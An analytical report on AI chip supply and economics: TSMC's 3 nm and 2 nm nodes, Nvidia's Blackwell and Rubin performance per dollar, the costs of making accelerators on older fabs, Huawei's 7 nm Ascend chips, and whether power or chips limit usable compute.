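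Later events give a stronger reason to doubt that investors expand one step at a time. Buyers have committed nearly $2 trillion without waiting to see the returns on each stage, and TSMC is building nearly 20 factories at once. TSMC's budgeting fits the stepwise pattern better, since the company checks demand carefully and raises its budget in steps.

Spending by the leading AI companies hasn't slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, compared with 2.2-fold in the original forecast. Higher prices may account for part of this growth in spending. Worldwide, growth in the compute sold each quarter has slowed since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But sales that year were growing from a very low base, so longer lead times may not be the cause. The 3 nm shortage will provide a better test of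 whether lead times slow growth in 2027, before most of the new fabs can relieve it.

### Why releases can continue while factories catch up

AI companies train and run new models mostly on chips they already have. Even if factories had stopped expanding at the end of 2025 and chip sales had stayed at 15.7 million H100-equivalents a year, the world's total AI computing capacity would still have grown 79% in 2026 and 31% in 2028, ignoring retired chips.

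A company can also use a larger share of its chips for training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if the company's total compute grew more slowly. The share can't keep rising indefinitely, because the company also needs chips to run its models for customers and to test new ideas.

Better software also lets companies improve models without new chips, so slow factories don't necessarily make releases less frequent. The 17 changes of leader all came during years when AI chips were in short supply. But the number of releases doesn't measure how much each one improves. A company could keep releasing a model every few months while the improvements got smaller.

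Whether a chip shortage slows new model releases depends partly on how far software can replace additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note its publisher describes as rough, argues that AI systems could speed up software progress even without more hardware. An older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that better hardware and software were unlikely to fully offset slower growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI, finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. A chip shortage could therefore slow software progress too, though the effect might take longer to appear in new models.

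## What a new process node adds to compute per dollar

Based on TSMC's stated gains and analysts' wafer prices, moving an AI chip from 5 nm to 3 nm gives buyers about 50% more performance per dollar, and moving it from 3 nm to 2 nm adds another 22% to 32%. At its long-run rate, performance per dollar more than doubles in the roughly three years between nodes, so much of the improvement has to come from sources other than new nodes. The biggest recent jump, from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips, did not involve a new node.

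### What TSMC promises

A new node fits more transistors into the same area. Designers can also run each transistor faster on the same power, or at the old speed on less power, but they can't get both gains in full. The table gives the gains for N3E, the main version of 3 nm, and N2P, which TSMC expects most 2 nm customers to use. The figures come from TSMC and two Tom's Hardware articles, *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* and *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*.

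| | 7 nm to 5 nm | 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E) | 3 nm to 2 nm (N2P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the same power | up to +15% | about +20% | +18% |
| Power at the same speed | −30% | over −30% | −36% |
| Logic density | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| Whole-chip density | not given | 1.3× | 1.15× |

Logic density covers only the circuits that calculate. A chip also holds SRAM, the fast memory on the die itself, and analog circuits, and these have almost stopped shrinking. SRAM cells are no smaller in N3E than in 5 nm, according to James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. For its whole-chip figures, TSMC assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, as SemiWiki explains. If the logic shrinks by a factor of 1.6 and nothing else shrinks, density rises by much less:

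> 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 1.23

That is close to TSMC's 1.3. An accelerator with more logic than this would gain more.

### What a transistor costs

The change in cost per transistor is the change in wafer price divided by the change in density. Epoch AI puts a 5 nm wafer at about $17,500 and a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. Press reports put a 2 nm wafer at roughly $30,000, but they disagree about the price of a 3 nm wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report of $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000.

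TSMC earned about $25.6 billion from 3 nm wafers in 2025 and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, shipped about 1.19 million of them. The average of about $21,600 per wafer favours the lower price, although some customers may well pay more.

| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Cost per transistor, 5 nm to 3 nm | Cost per transistor, 3 nm to 2 nm |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −12% | +30% |
| $21,600 | −5% | +21% |
| $26,000 | +14% | 0% |

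Based on the whole-chip density used in the table, a transistor costs about 15% more at 2 nm than at 5 nm, while a logic transistor costs 11% less. The disputed price cancels out when the two steps are combined.

Design & Reuse calls 2 nm the first major node at which the cost per transistor rises. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) mentions an analysis that found the cost hasn't fallen in more than a decade. The two accounts differ about the past, but neither supports the old assumption that each node makes transistors much cheaper.

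Low yields make a new node more expensive at first. Epoch AI says that 50% to 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer typically work, and fewer when the dies are large, as in accelerators. If 80% of dies work on the old node and only 60% on the new one, each good die on the new node costs a third more than it would if yields were equal. TSMC's original 3 nm process tolerated little variation in manufacturing, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility*. A later version, N3E, gave up some density for better yields.

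Design also adds to the cost of each chip. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) cites an estimate of $725 million to develop one 2 nm chip. That comes to $14,500 per unit for a company that sells 50,000 of them, but only $725 for a company that sells a million, which is a small part of the price of an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Why buyers gain even when transistors cost more

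Silicon is a small part of the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that all the parts of an Nvidia H200, including its memory and packaging, cost $3,480. The chip sold for about $26,000 in 2025.

Nvidia's Rubin, the 3 nm successor to Blackwell, is an example of how a move to 2 nm could affect a GPU's price. SemiAnalysis's estimate that 109,000 wafers would make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs implies 0.16 of a wafer for each GPU, or about $3,100 at $20,000 a wafer. At the 2 nm price, the same area of silicon would cost $4,700. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that Nvidia charges $55,000 for a Rubin GPU. Adding only the extra $1,600 would raise that price by 3%. If Nvidia added four times as much, to keep its gross margin near 75%, the price would rise by 11%.

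The buyer would get 15% more transistors running 18% faster, or about 36% more performance. Performance per dollar would rise by 22% to 32%, even though each transistor would cost 30% more. Moving from 5 nm to 3 nm would raise it by about 50%, because density rises more and the wafer price rises less. Both results assume mature yields, a design that uses all the extra transistors, and a buyer who can supply more electricity to each chip.

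### The Blackwell jump came from design

TSMC makes Hopper chips on its 4N process and Blackwell chips on 4NP, both of which belong to the 5 nm family despite their names. Epoch AI lists them with N5 and uses 5 nm wafer prices for the B200 and B300, and TSMC describes its own 4 nm process as an enhanced version of 5 nm. N4P, the standard enhanced version, is 11% faster than N5.

The next table gives Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar, in 2025 dollars.

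| Chip | Process | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | 0.65 |
| H100 at its 2023 price | 5 nm family | 0.82 |
| H100 at its 2025 price | 5 nm family | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 5 nm family | 1.75 |
| GB300 | 5 nm family | 2.3 |

The H100 is a full process node ahead of the A100, yet in 2023 a dollar spent on an H100 bought only about 26% more performance than a dollar spent on an A100. The H100's rated performance is about 3.2 times the A100's, so buyers must have been paying about 2.5 times as much for it, and Nvidia kept most of the gain.

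Compute per dollar rose 75% from the H100 to the GB200 without a full node change. Each Blackwell GPU joins two large dies in one package and has an 8-bit rating about 2.5 times the H100's, so each die is only about 25% faster than an H100. Most of the gain for buyers came from getting two dies for about 45% more money, which Nvidia could afford to offer because a die costs so little to make.

The GB300 improves on the GB200 mainly in arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, where its rating is 50% higher. Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations by bits, so it counts this gain in full, but a developer who works at 8 bits gets more memory and no faster arithmetic. Counting at 8 bits also lowers the total compute sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 from about 5.4 million H100-equivalents to about 4.4 million.

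Epoch AI says that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further gains from shrinking them. Chipmakers can keep joining dies for longer, but each extra die needs its own silicon, and a bigger package needs more of TSMC's packaging capacity.

Google's TPU v6e scores 5.8 on the same scale, partly because its price leaves out the designer's profit. An H200 would score about 7.5 if it sold for the cost of its parts, a far larger effect than any process node has ever had.

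Peak ratings also don't measure improvements in memory bandwidth and in the links between chips. Fast links, for example, let the GPUs in a rack run a large model as if they were one machine. These improvements are the main reasons capacity for agentic inference has grown so much faster than 8-bit compute.

Nvidia's claims for Rubin rely heavily on gains of this kind. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that a Rubin rack produces about 10 times as many tokens (the units of text a model generates) per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor, at a tenth of the cost per token. Such figures depend heavily on the comparison, as a SemiAnalysis test described in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* shows. At 170 tokens a second per user, Rubin delivered up to 67 times as much throughput per dollar of total cost as a GB300 rack.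 The older rack can probably serve very few users at that speed, so almost any improvement looks enormous. SemiAnalysis estimated that Rubin would earn 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 setup, which is a better guide to what a data-centre owner gains.

### Why improvement comes in steps

Average performance per dollar rises while buyers switch to a new generation of chips and then levels off, as it did at the end of 2025. Suppose an old chip delivers 1 unit of performance per dollar, its successor delivers 2, and a quarter of all spending moves to the new chip every three months. The average rises from 1 to 2 over a year and then stays there, even though nothing has gone wrong with chip-making.

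Blackwell's growth followed this pattern. Its share of worldwide spending on AI chips rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 47%, 60%, 72% and 79% in the four quarters of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. By the start of 2026, buyers had little left to gain from switching to Blackwell, and Rubin wasn't ready. Epoch AI thinks this lull may explain the recent slowdown in compute growth.

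The lull ended in August 2026, when Nvidia delivered its first Rubin racks to paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that NVIDIA (2026) announced, and close to Blackwell's share of worldwide chip spending at the same stage. The systems are expensive, so the number of chips was modest. Tom's Hardware estimated beforehand that $20 billion would buy between 183,500 and 286,100 Rubin GPUs if Nvidia sold them only in full racks.

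### What Rubin adds per dollar

*NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 60% more than Blackwell's 208 billion. Based on Nvidia's specifications, Rubin's performance on Epoch AI's measure is nearly nine times that of an H100 and about 2.3 times that of a GB300. If performance rose in proportion to transistor count, the new node would explain a factor of about 1.6 in the gain over the GB300, and design and higher power would explain the remaining factor of about 1.4.

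At Morgan Stanley's price of $55,000, Rubin would score about 4.2 on Epoch AI's scale, or 80% more than the GB300. The gain for someone buying a whole rack is much smaller. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Both hold 72 GPUs, so the buyer gets 2.3 times the performance for 1.95 times the money, or about 20% more performance per dollar.

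The difference comes from the cost of everything around the GPUs, including about $2 million of memory. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, so GPUs make up roughly three-quarters of the cost of a GB300 rack, compared with about half for a Rubin rack. Performance per dollar spent on accelerators rises sharply, but the share of capex spent on them falls.

These are rough estimates. In March, a source told Tom's Hardware that the rack would cost about $7 million, which would make the improvement 33%. For developers who work at 8-bit precision, where the GB300 has no advantage over the GB200, the improvement is about 80% even at $7.8 million.

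Nvidia is absorbing some of the higher costs. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) links the change to growing Rubin shipments, while Nvidia attributes it to more expensive components and contracts with prices agreed earlier. To keep its old margin, Nvidia would have had to charge about 13% more.

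The first Rubin quarter supports the lull explanation, though one quarter is weak evidence. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 21% from the previous quarter, and Rubin's share of sales probably raised performance per dollar by between 4% (using the 20% gain per rack) and 15% (using the 80% gain per chip). That would mean the compute Nvidia sold grew by 25% to 39% in three months, at or above its usual rate of 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. If Rubin's share of sales rises as quickly as Blackwell's did, growth should stay above that rate through much of 2027, unless the shortage of 3 nm wafers holds it back.

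### What a delayed node would change

If 2 nm production had slipped by a year, the chips planned for it would have been made on 3 nm, and their buyers would have got 18% to 24% less performance per dollar until 2 nm was ready. Average performance per dollar across all chips would have fallen less, because most spending goes to chips on older nodes. AMD plans to use 2 nm for its MI450 accelerators, according to OC3D's *TSMC starts N2 volume production, starting its 2nm era*, but Rubin uses 3 nm. If a quarter of all chip spending would otherwise have gone to 2 nm accelerators, the average would have been 5% to 7% lower.

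A delayed node does more damage where electricity or wafers are scarce. N2P's 36% power saving lets a data centre with a fixed power supply do about 56% more arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which compounds to about 2.7-fold in three years, so the node provides more than two-fifths of the usual three-year progress. When TSMC's factories are full, designers can't make up for a late node by joining more dies, because every extra die uses wafer area that could have gone into another chip.

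Delays to later nodes may matter less to buyers. TSMC says it is targeting an 8% to 10% speed gain over N2P and up to 10% more density with A16, its next process for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumoured price for A16 wafers 50% above that of 2 nm wafers. If the rumour is right, the same calculation gives only a 2% to 15% gain in performance per dollar, and the main reason to move would be the 15% to 20% power saving.

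If a new node arrived late, buyers could still switch to better chips already on sale, which was the main source of improvement in compute per dollar in 2025. Designers could still add memory bandwidth and build better racks. Prices could also fall. If Nvidia accepted a gross margin of 65% instead of 75%, its chips would cost 29% less and each dollar would buy 40% more performance, a bigger gain than the move to 2 nm offers.

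## What it costs to make AI chips on older process nodes

When TSMC's 3 nm lines are full, chip designers could order accelerators from older fabs. Based on the gains TSMC states for each node, matching one 3 nm chip would take about 1.3 to 1.6 chips at 5 nm, or 2 to 2.7 at 7 nm. The extra chips would need more electricity, and usually more packaging and memory. Older fabs can therefore add to total computing power if those inputs are available, but each dollar spent there buys less of it.

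### The case for older fabs

In an interview with Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that 7 nm fabs might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips. He assumed that these fabs make as many wafers as the 3 nm fabs and that each wafer yields half as much compute. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion. That is only about a threefold gain over two generations, and some of it came from design improvements that engineers could reuse at 7 nm.

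Making AI chips on older process nodes works only if older fabs have spare capacity for AI orders, the chips are worth their full cost, and advanced logic is the scarcest input.

The interviewer's estimate of the extra capacity looks too high. He guessed that each node produces 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, so 1.8 million wafers would make about 33 gigawatts of them. If a 7 nm wafer provides half as much compute, a year's production at 7 nm would be equivalent to about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips. That would still be a lot, since Patel expects the US to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. But AI chip designers would have to take every 7 nm wafer from the companies that buy them now.

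Nvidia already uses the older 5 nm node as a fallback, since it still sells Blackwell chips alongside Rubin. TSMC may not have much spare 5 nm capacity, though, because it is converting some of its 5 nm machines to 3 nm work.

### How many A100s match an H100

The H100, a 5 nm-family chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, so matching it takes about 3.2 A100s:

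> 989 ÷ 312 ≈ 3.2

Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. Matching one H100 would take about 3.2 A100s, which would draw about 1,270 watts, or 1.8 times as much power. Each chip also has its own package and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the A100s would use about 16 stacks instead of five. Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000, and Epoch's performance-per-dollar figures imply that 3.2 A100s cost about $38,000.

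This comparison makes 7 nm look worse than it is, because the H100 also has a newer design. TSMC's stated density and speed gains from 7 nm to 5 nm would together make a chip up to about 2.1 times as fast. The rest of the H100's advantage, a factor of at least 1.5, must come from its design. If engineers could bring all of those design improvements to 7 nm, about two 7 nm chips would match one H100. The power gap would shrink too, since by TSMC's figures the same circuit uses about 43% more power at 7 nm than at 5 nm at the same speed.

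The next table estimates what it would take to match a 3 nm chip with the same design made on an older process. For 7 nm, it uses Epoch AI's transistor densities of 113 million per square millimetre for China's best 7 nm process and 224 million for TSMC's 3 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that the Chinese process is about as dense as N6, TSMC's improved version of 7 nm. The other figures come from TSMC.

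| How the 3 nm chip uses its advantage | 5 nm chips needed | Electricity at 5 nm | 7 nm chips needed | Electricity at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher speed | 1.6 | 1.2× | 2.7 | 1.4× |
| Lower power | 1.3 | 1.4× | 2.0 | 2.0× |

### When memory is scarcer than logic

Suppose a designer has enough 3 nm dies for 800,000 accelerators, and enough HBM and packaging for 1 million. It can use 7 nm dies in the other 200,000. If 2.7 of these accelerators match one 3 nm accelerator, total compute rises by about 9%. But if there is only enough HBM for 800,000 accelerators, every 7 nm accelerator takes memory that a 3 nm one could have used, so each swap loses almost two-thirds of that accelerator's compute.

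Nvidia faces a similar choice between Blackwell and Rubin. The GB300 and Rubin each carry 288 GB of HBM, so matching Rubin's peak compute with GB300s takes about 2.3 times as much memory. It takes only about 1.7 times as many memory wafers, because Rubin's newer HBM uses more wafer area per bit.

Older nodes may not save time on ASML's EUV machines, although fabs can make 7 nm logic without them. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 2 million passes through an EUV machine, including about 0.85 million for memory. A switch to 7 nm would leave only the memory passes, but those would rise to between 1.7 million and 2.3 million if the amount of memory grows with the number of chips. In that case, total EUV use could fall or rise by up to about 15%.

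Designers could reduce this problem by placing several older-node dies around the same HBM stacks. If the amount of memory stayed the same, EUV use would fall by more than half, but the larger packages would need more packaging capacity.

### Slower links between more chips

Patel thinks the industry might turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough, but that this is unlikely on a large scale. He mainly objects that comparing chips by operations per second understates how much worse the older ones would be, because large models run on many chips at once. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had split its model across 160 GPUs more than a year before the interview.

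Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more of the work on each chip, so less data has to cross the slower links between chips.

Patel gives the example of Hopper and Blackwell chips running two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5. He says Blackwell performs about 20 times as well at 100 tokens a second, although its rated speed is only two or three times higher. But both chips belong to the 5 nm family, so most of that gap must come from networking and design. Patel accepts that engineers could apply some of these improvements to 7 nm chips, though not all of Rubin's.

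Patel said designers could join more old dies in one package, and pointed to Tesla's Dojo, which combined 25 chips in a wafer-sized unit. But Dojo had no HBM, and larger packages are harder to cool and to supply with data. He added that designers can join 3 nm dies in the same way, so bigger packages don't help 7 nm catch up. This limitation matters less if all the 3 nm dies are already taken, because a 7 nm chip may then be the only option.

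### Whether the chips would pay for themselves

Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Getting the same compute from A100s would cost 26% more for the chips, at 2023 prices, and 81% more for power. If the total cost rises by between 26% and 81%, it comes to about $1.80 to $2.50 an hour. Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s, so newly made A100s might just about break even at the highest rents. A modern 7 nm design would do better, but this estimate leaves out the extra network equipment needed to connect three times as many chips.

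At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the A100s' extra 570 watts would add less than 6 cents an hour to the electricity bill, but providing the power capacity costs much more. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, so chips that need twice as much power would add $14 billion to the cost of matching a one-gigawatt site's compute. If the site can't get more power, the older chips will take up capacity that newer ones could use more efficiently.

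In 2020, CSET warned that running an AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose processors could cost tens to thousands of times more than on leading-edge AI chips. That range overstates the cost difference between 3 nm and 7 nm chips because it includes general-purpose processors and much older chips.

Using older fabs would increase total compute but reduce compute per dollar of capital spending. Moving a chip from 5 nm to 3 nm raises performance per dollar by about 50%, so a dollar spent on the 5 nm version buys about a third less performance. If a quarter of chip spending went to 5 nm chips because 3 nm fabs were full, average performance per dollar would be about 8% lower than if it had all gone to 3 nm.

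### What Huawei gets from 7 nm

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, must use older nodes because US export controls keep it from using TSMC and keep China's main foundry, SMIC, from buying EUV machines. SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, on its most advanced 7 nm process, N+3. Epoch AI reports that the 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit performance. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100.

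Whether Huawei's Ascend 950DT is better value than Nvidia's B300 depends on the workload. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit performance per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A chip made on an older node could therefore be good value for generating text, which often depends more on bandwidth than on computing speed.

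SMIC's biggest manufacturing problem is low yield, the share of dies that work. To show why large dies are harder to make, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. If defects are equally common on larger dies, their yield is:

> yield = 0.70^(die area ÷ 137)

For an 800-square-millimetre die, that gives a yield of 12%. Huawei's previous accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, which would give a yield of about 18%. The 950's two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, which raises the yield to about 35%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve the yield.

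Published yield estimates are similarly low. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* puts SMIC's 7 nm yield at 20% and reports that about three-quarters of 910Cs survive packaging. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a later estimate of 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC. At those yields, SMIC needs about 3.5 times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working dies. Huawei plans to use SMIC's N+3 process for large AI chips, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* argues that it won't be viable for them.

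Production is also slow. According to a report reposted by SoylentNews, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer start to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. SemiAnalysis says SMIC has used little of its capacity for Ascend dies because small phone processors are a better business at such low yields.

Even so, Epoch AI says the main bottleneck for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than logic. It expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. It expects half of the chips to use slower memory, only about 240,000 to use Chinese HBM, and the rest to depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

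### What Huawei's systems need instead

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's system has almost twice the computing power and 3.6 times the memory. It uses about four times the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. For the same peak compute, Huawei uses about twice as much memory and a little over twice as much electricity. The older process node alone should raise electricity use by no more than about 43%, so the rest of the increase probably comes from the chip's design and the many optical links.

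Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a larger example. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates their combined compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. The site has 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

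The 7% figure mostly reflects how few chips Huawei has at the site, so power efficiency is a better guide to the effect of using an older node. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, which means a Chinese site with the same power supply would have about 40% of the compute. China can accept this more easily than the US because its data centres are short of chips rather than electricity.

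The next Ascend chips may need even more power per unit of rated compute. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, using 135 megawatts. That is about 3.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kilowatts at the site today. The new building will use the Ascend 950, which has dies made by SMIC, but the estimate also depends on assumptions about how full the building will be.

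### How export controls distort the comparison

Using TSMC's older fabs would probably cost less than Huawei's experience suggests. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has to print very fine patterns in repeated steps on older machines, while TSMC's 7 nm process is mature and has high yields. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's N+3 process matches the density of TSMC's N6 but costs more and is less mature. Export controls also restrict Huawei's supply of HBM, which designers elsewhere can buy if they pay enough.

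Software adds to the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, while its rating implies 76%. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI says DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, but only to run its models, not to train them. A 7 nm Nvidia chip would avoid much of this loss because it could use Nvidia's software.

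TSMC made many of the dies in Huawei's 910C. Huawei got around the export controls by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through a shell company. The power figures for CloudMatrix and Horinger therefore reflect Huawei's designs on TSMC's 7 nm process more than SMIC's manufacturing.

Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips even for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. That demand doesn't show that buyers elsewhere would want similar chips, because Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips and their government is pushing them to use domestic ones.

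### Why old chips keep their value

The owner of an H100 that is already in a data centre can keep using it without spending more capex on chips, because it needs only power, space and maintenance. Making a new chip on an older node such as 7 nm also requires new HBM and packaging.

By early 2026, AI companies were signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a rental price of $2 in 2024. Some investors had expected old GPUs to lose their value quickly. Patel says the investor Michael Burry argued that they would last three years or less. In Patel's account of this view, each new Nvidia generation offers three or four times the performance for 1.5 to 2 times the price, so the H100's rental price would fall to about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

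Those lower prices depend on buyers being able to get as many new chips as they want. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $3 an hour. If anyone can rent one, nobody has a good reason to pay more than $1 an hour for an H100. But if the new chips have sold out, a company that can earn $4 an hour with an H100 may pay far more than $1 an hour to rent it.

Better models have also made old chips more productive. Patel says OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is both better and cheaper to run than GPT-4. The same H100 can therefore produce more text, and customers will pay more for that text.

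Patel doesn't name the companies behind the highest rents, and those deals may not be typical. Many GPUs are rented on long contracts, so the current price reflects only a small part of the market. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has over 98% of its compute on contracts of more than three years. If enough Rubin chips become available, H100 rents could still fall towards the lower figures.

A shortage of electricity can make it worth replacing old chips even while they are still profitable. Swapping A100s for H100s gives about 1.8 times as much peak compute for the same chip power.

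## From chips sold to compute that can be used

At the recent growth rate, a wait of two quarters between sale and use means about 37% of the AI compute sold so far isn't running yet. The wait slows growth in usable compute only if it gets longer. Once chips are running, memory and the links between chips largely determine how much of their peak performance they achieve. Both have improved so much that capacity for running AI agents has grown nearly twice as fast as peak ratings.

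### How a delay changes the compute in use

The compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count. If every chip takes equally long to install, the chips starting work today come from an earlier, smaller quarter of sales:

> share switched on = 2.5^(−delay in years)

The share is 80% with a one-quarter delay and 63% with a two-quarter delay. After several years of steady growth, the same shares apply to the total stock. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are similar, at about 80% and 60%.

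With a constant delay, compute in use still grows 2.5-fold a year, a few months behind sales. But if the delay lengthens from one quarter to two over a year, compute in use grows only about 2.0-fold that year. If the delay then shortens to one quarter again over the next year, growth rises to 3.1-fold, even though chip sales grow at the same rate throughout.

The idle share also depends on how fast sales grow. If they grew only 40% a year, a two-quarter delay would leave about 15% of compute idle instead of 37%. Compute in use would therefore keep growing quickly for a while after chip sales slowed.

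### Whether power or chips are scarcer

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company had chips in inventory it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings with power. A year later, Microsoft still had trouble getting capacity on time, and it blamed outside suppliers for its lower-than-expected capital spending.

TSMC's C.C. Wei gave investors the opposite account in January 2026. According to Stratechery, Wei said a cloud company had told him that it started working on its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. He said he had also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and that it was "so far, so good". His evidence is partly second-hand, and a cloud company that wants TSMC to build more fabs has a reason to emphasise silicon. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also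 thinks the power problem can be solved.

The cost of power equipment supports Patel's view. If generators and turbines make up 6% of the cost of a one-gigawatt, $44 billion data centre, they cost about $2.6 billion. The computing hardware costs $30 billion, so if it lasts five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes about $3 billion. A company could pay double for generators and turbines and still save money if it got its power six months sooner. This works less well if every company tries it at once, because turbine makers' output is also limited.

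Nadella and Wei can both be right, because one company may have chips but no finished building while another has a data center with power but no chips. High rents for old GPUs don't show whether chips or power is scarcer, since a rented GPU comes with its power connection. Chips were probably the tighter limit overall in 2026. TSMC's 3 nm lines were full, and buyers with many idle accelerators would have had little reason to keep ordering more. Cloud companies also easily found customers for the capacity they switched on. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in late 2025 that the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it.

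A single site can run short of power even when there is enough elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks that let several buildings or regions work as one system. This makes more sites usable, but data takes longer to travel between them, so chips may spend more time waiting for it.

### How much of its peak a chip achieves in training

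For training, engineers measure utilisation by comparing the arithmetic a model needs with what the chips could have done at their peak rate:

> utilisation = operations the model needs ÷ (peak rate per chip × number of chips × time)

AI companies rarely publish this figure for their newest models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% for Llama 3, which Meta trained on up to about 16,000 H100s.

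Chips lose time in training mainly because each one has to wait for results from the others. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek* reports that Nvidia claims about 97% scaling efficiency in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. At that efficiency, quadrupling the number of Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 would make training about 3.9 times as fast. Real clusters are much larger than those tested. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GPUs, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 550,000.

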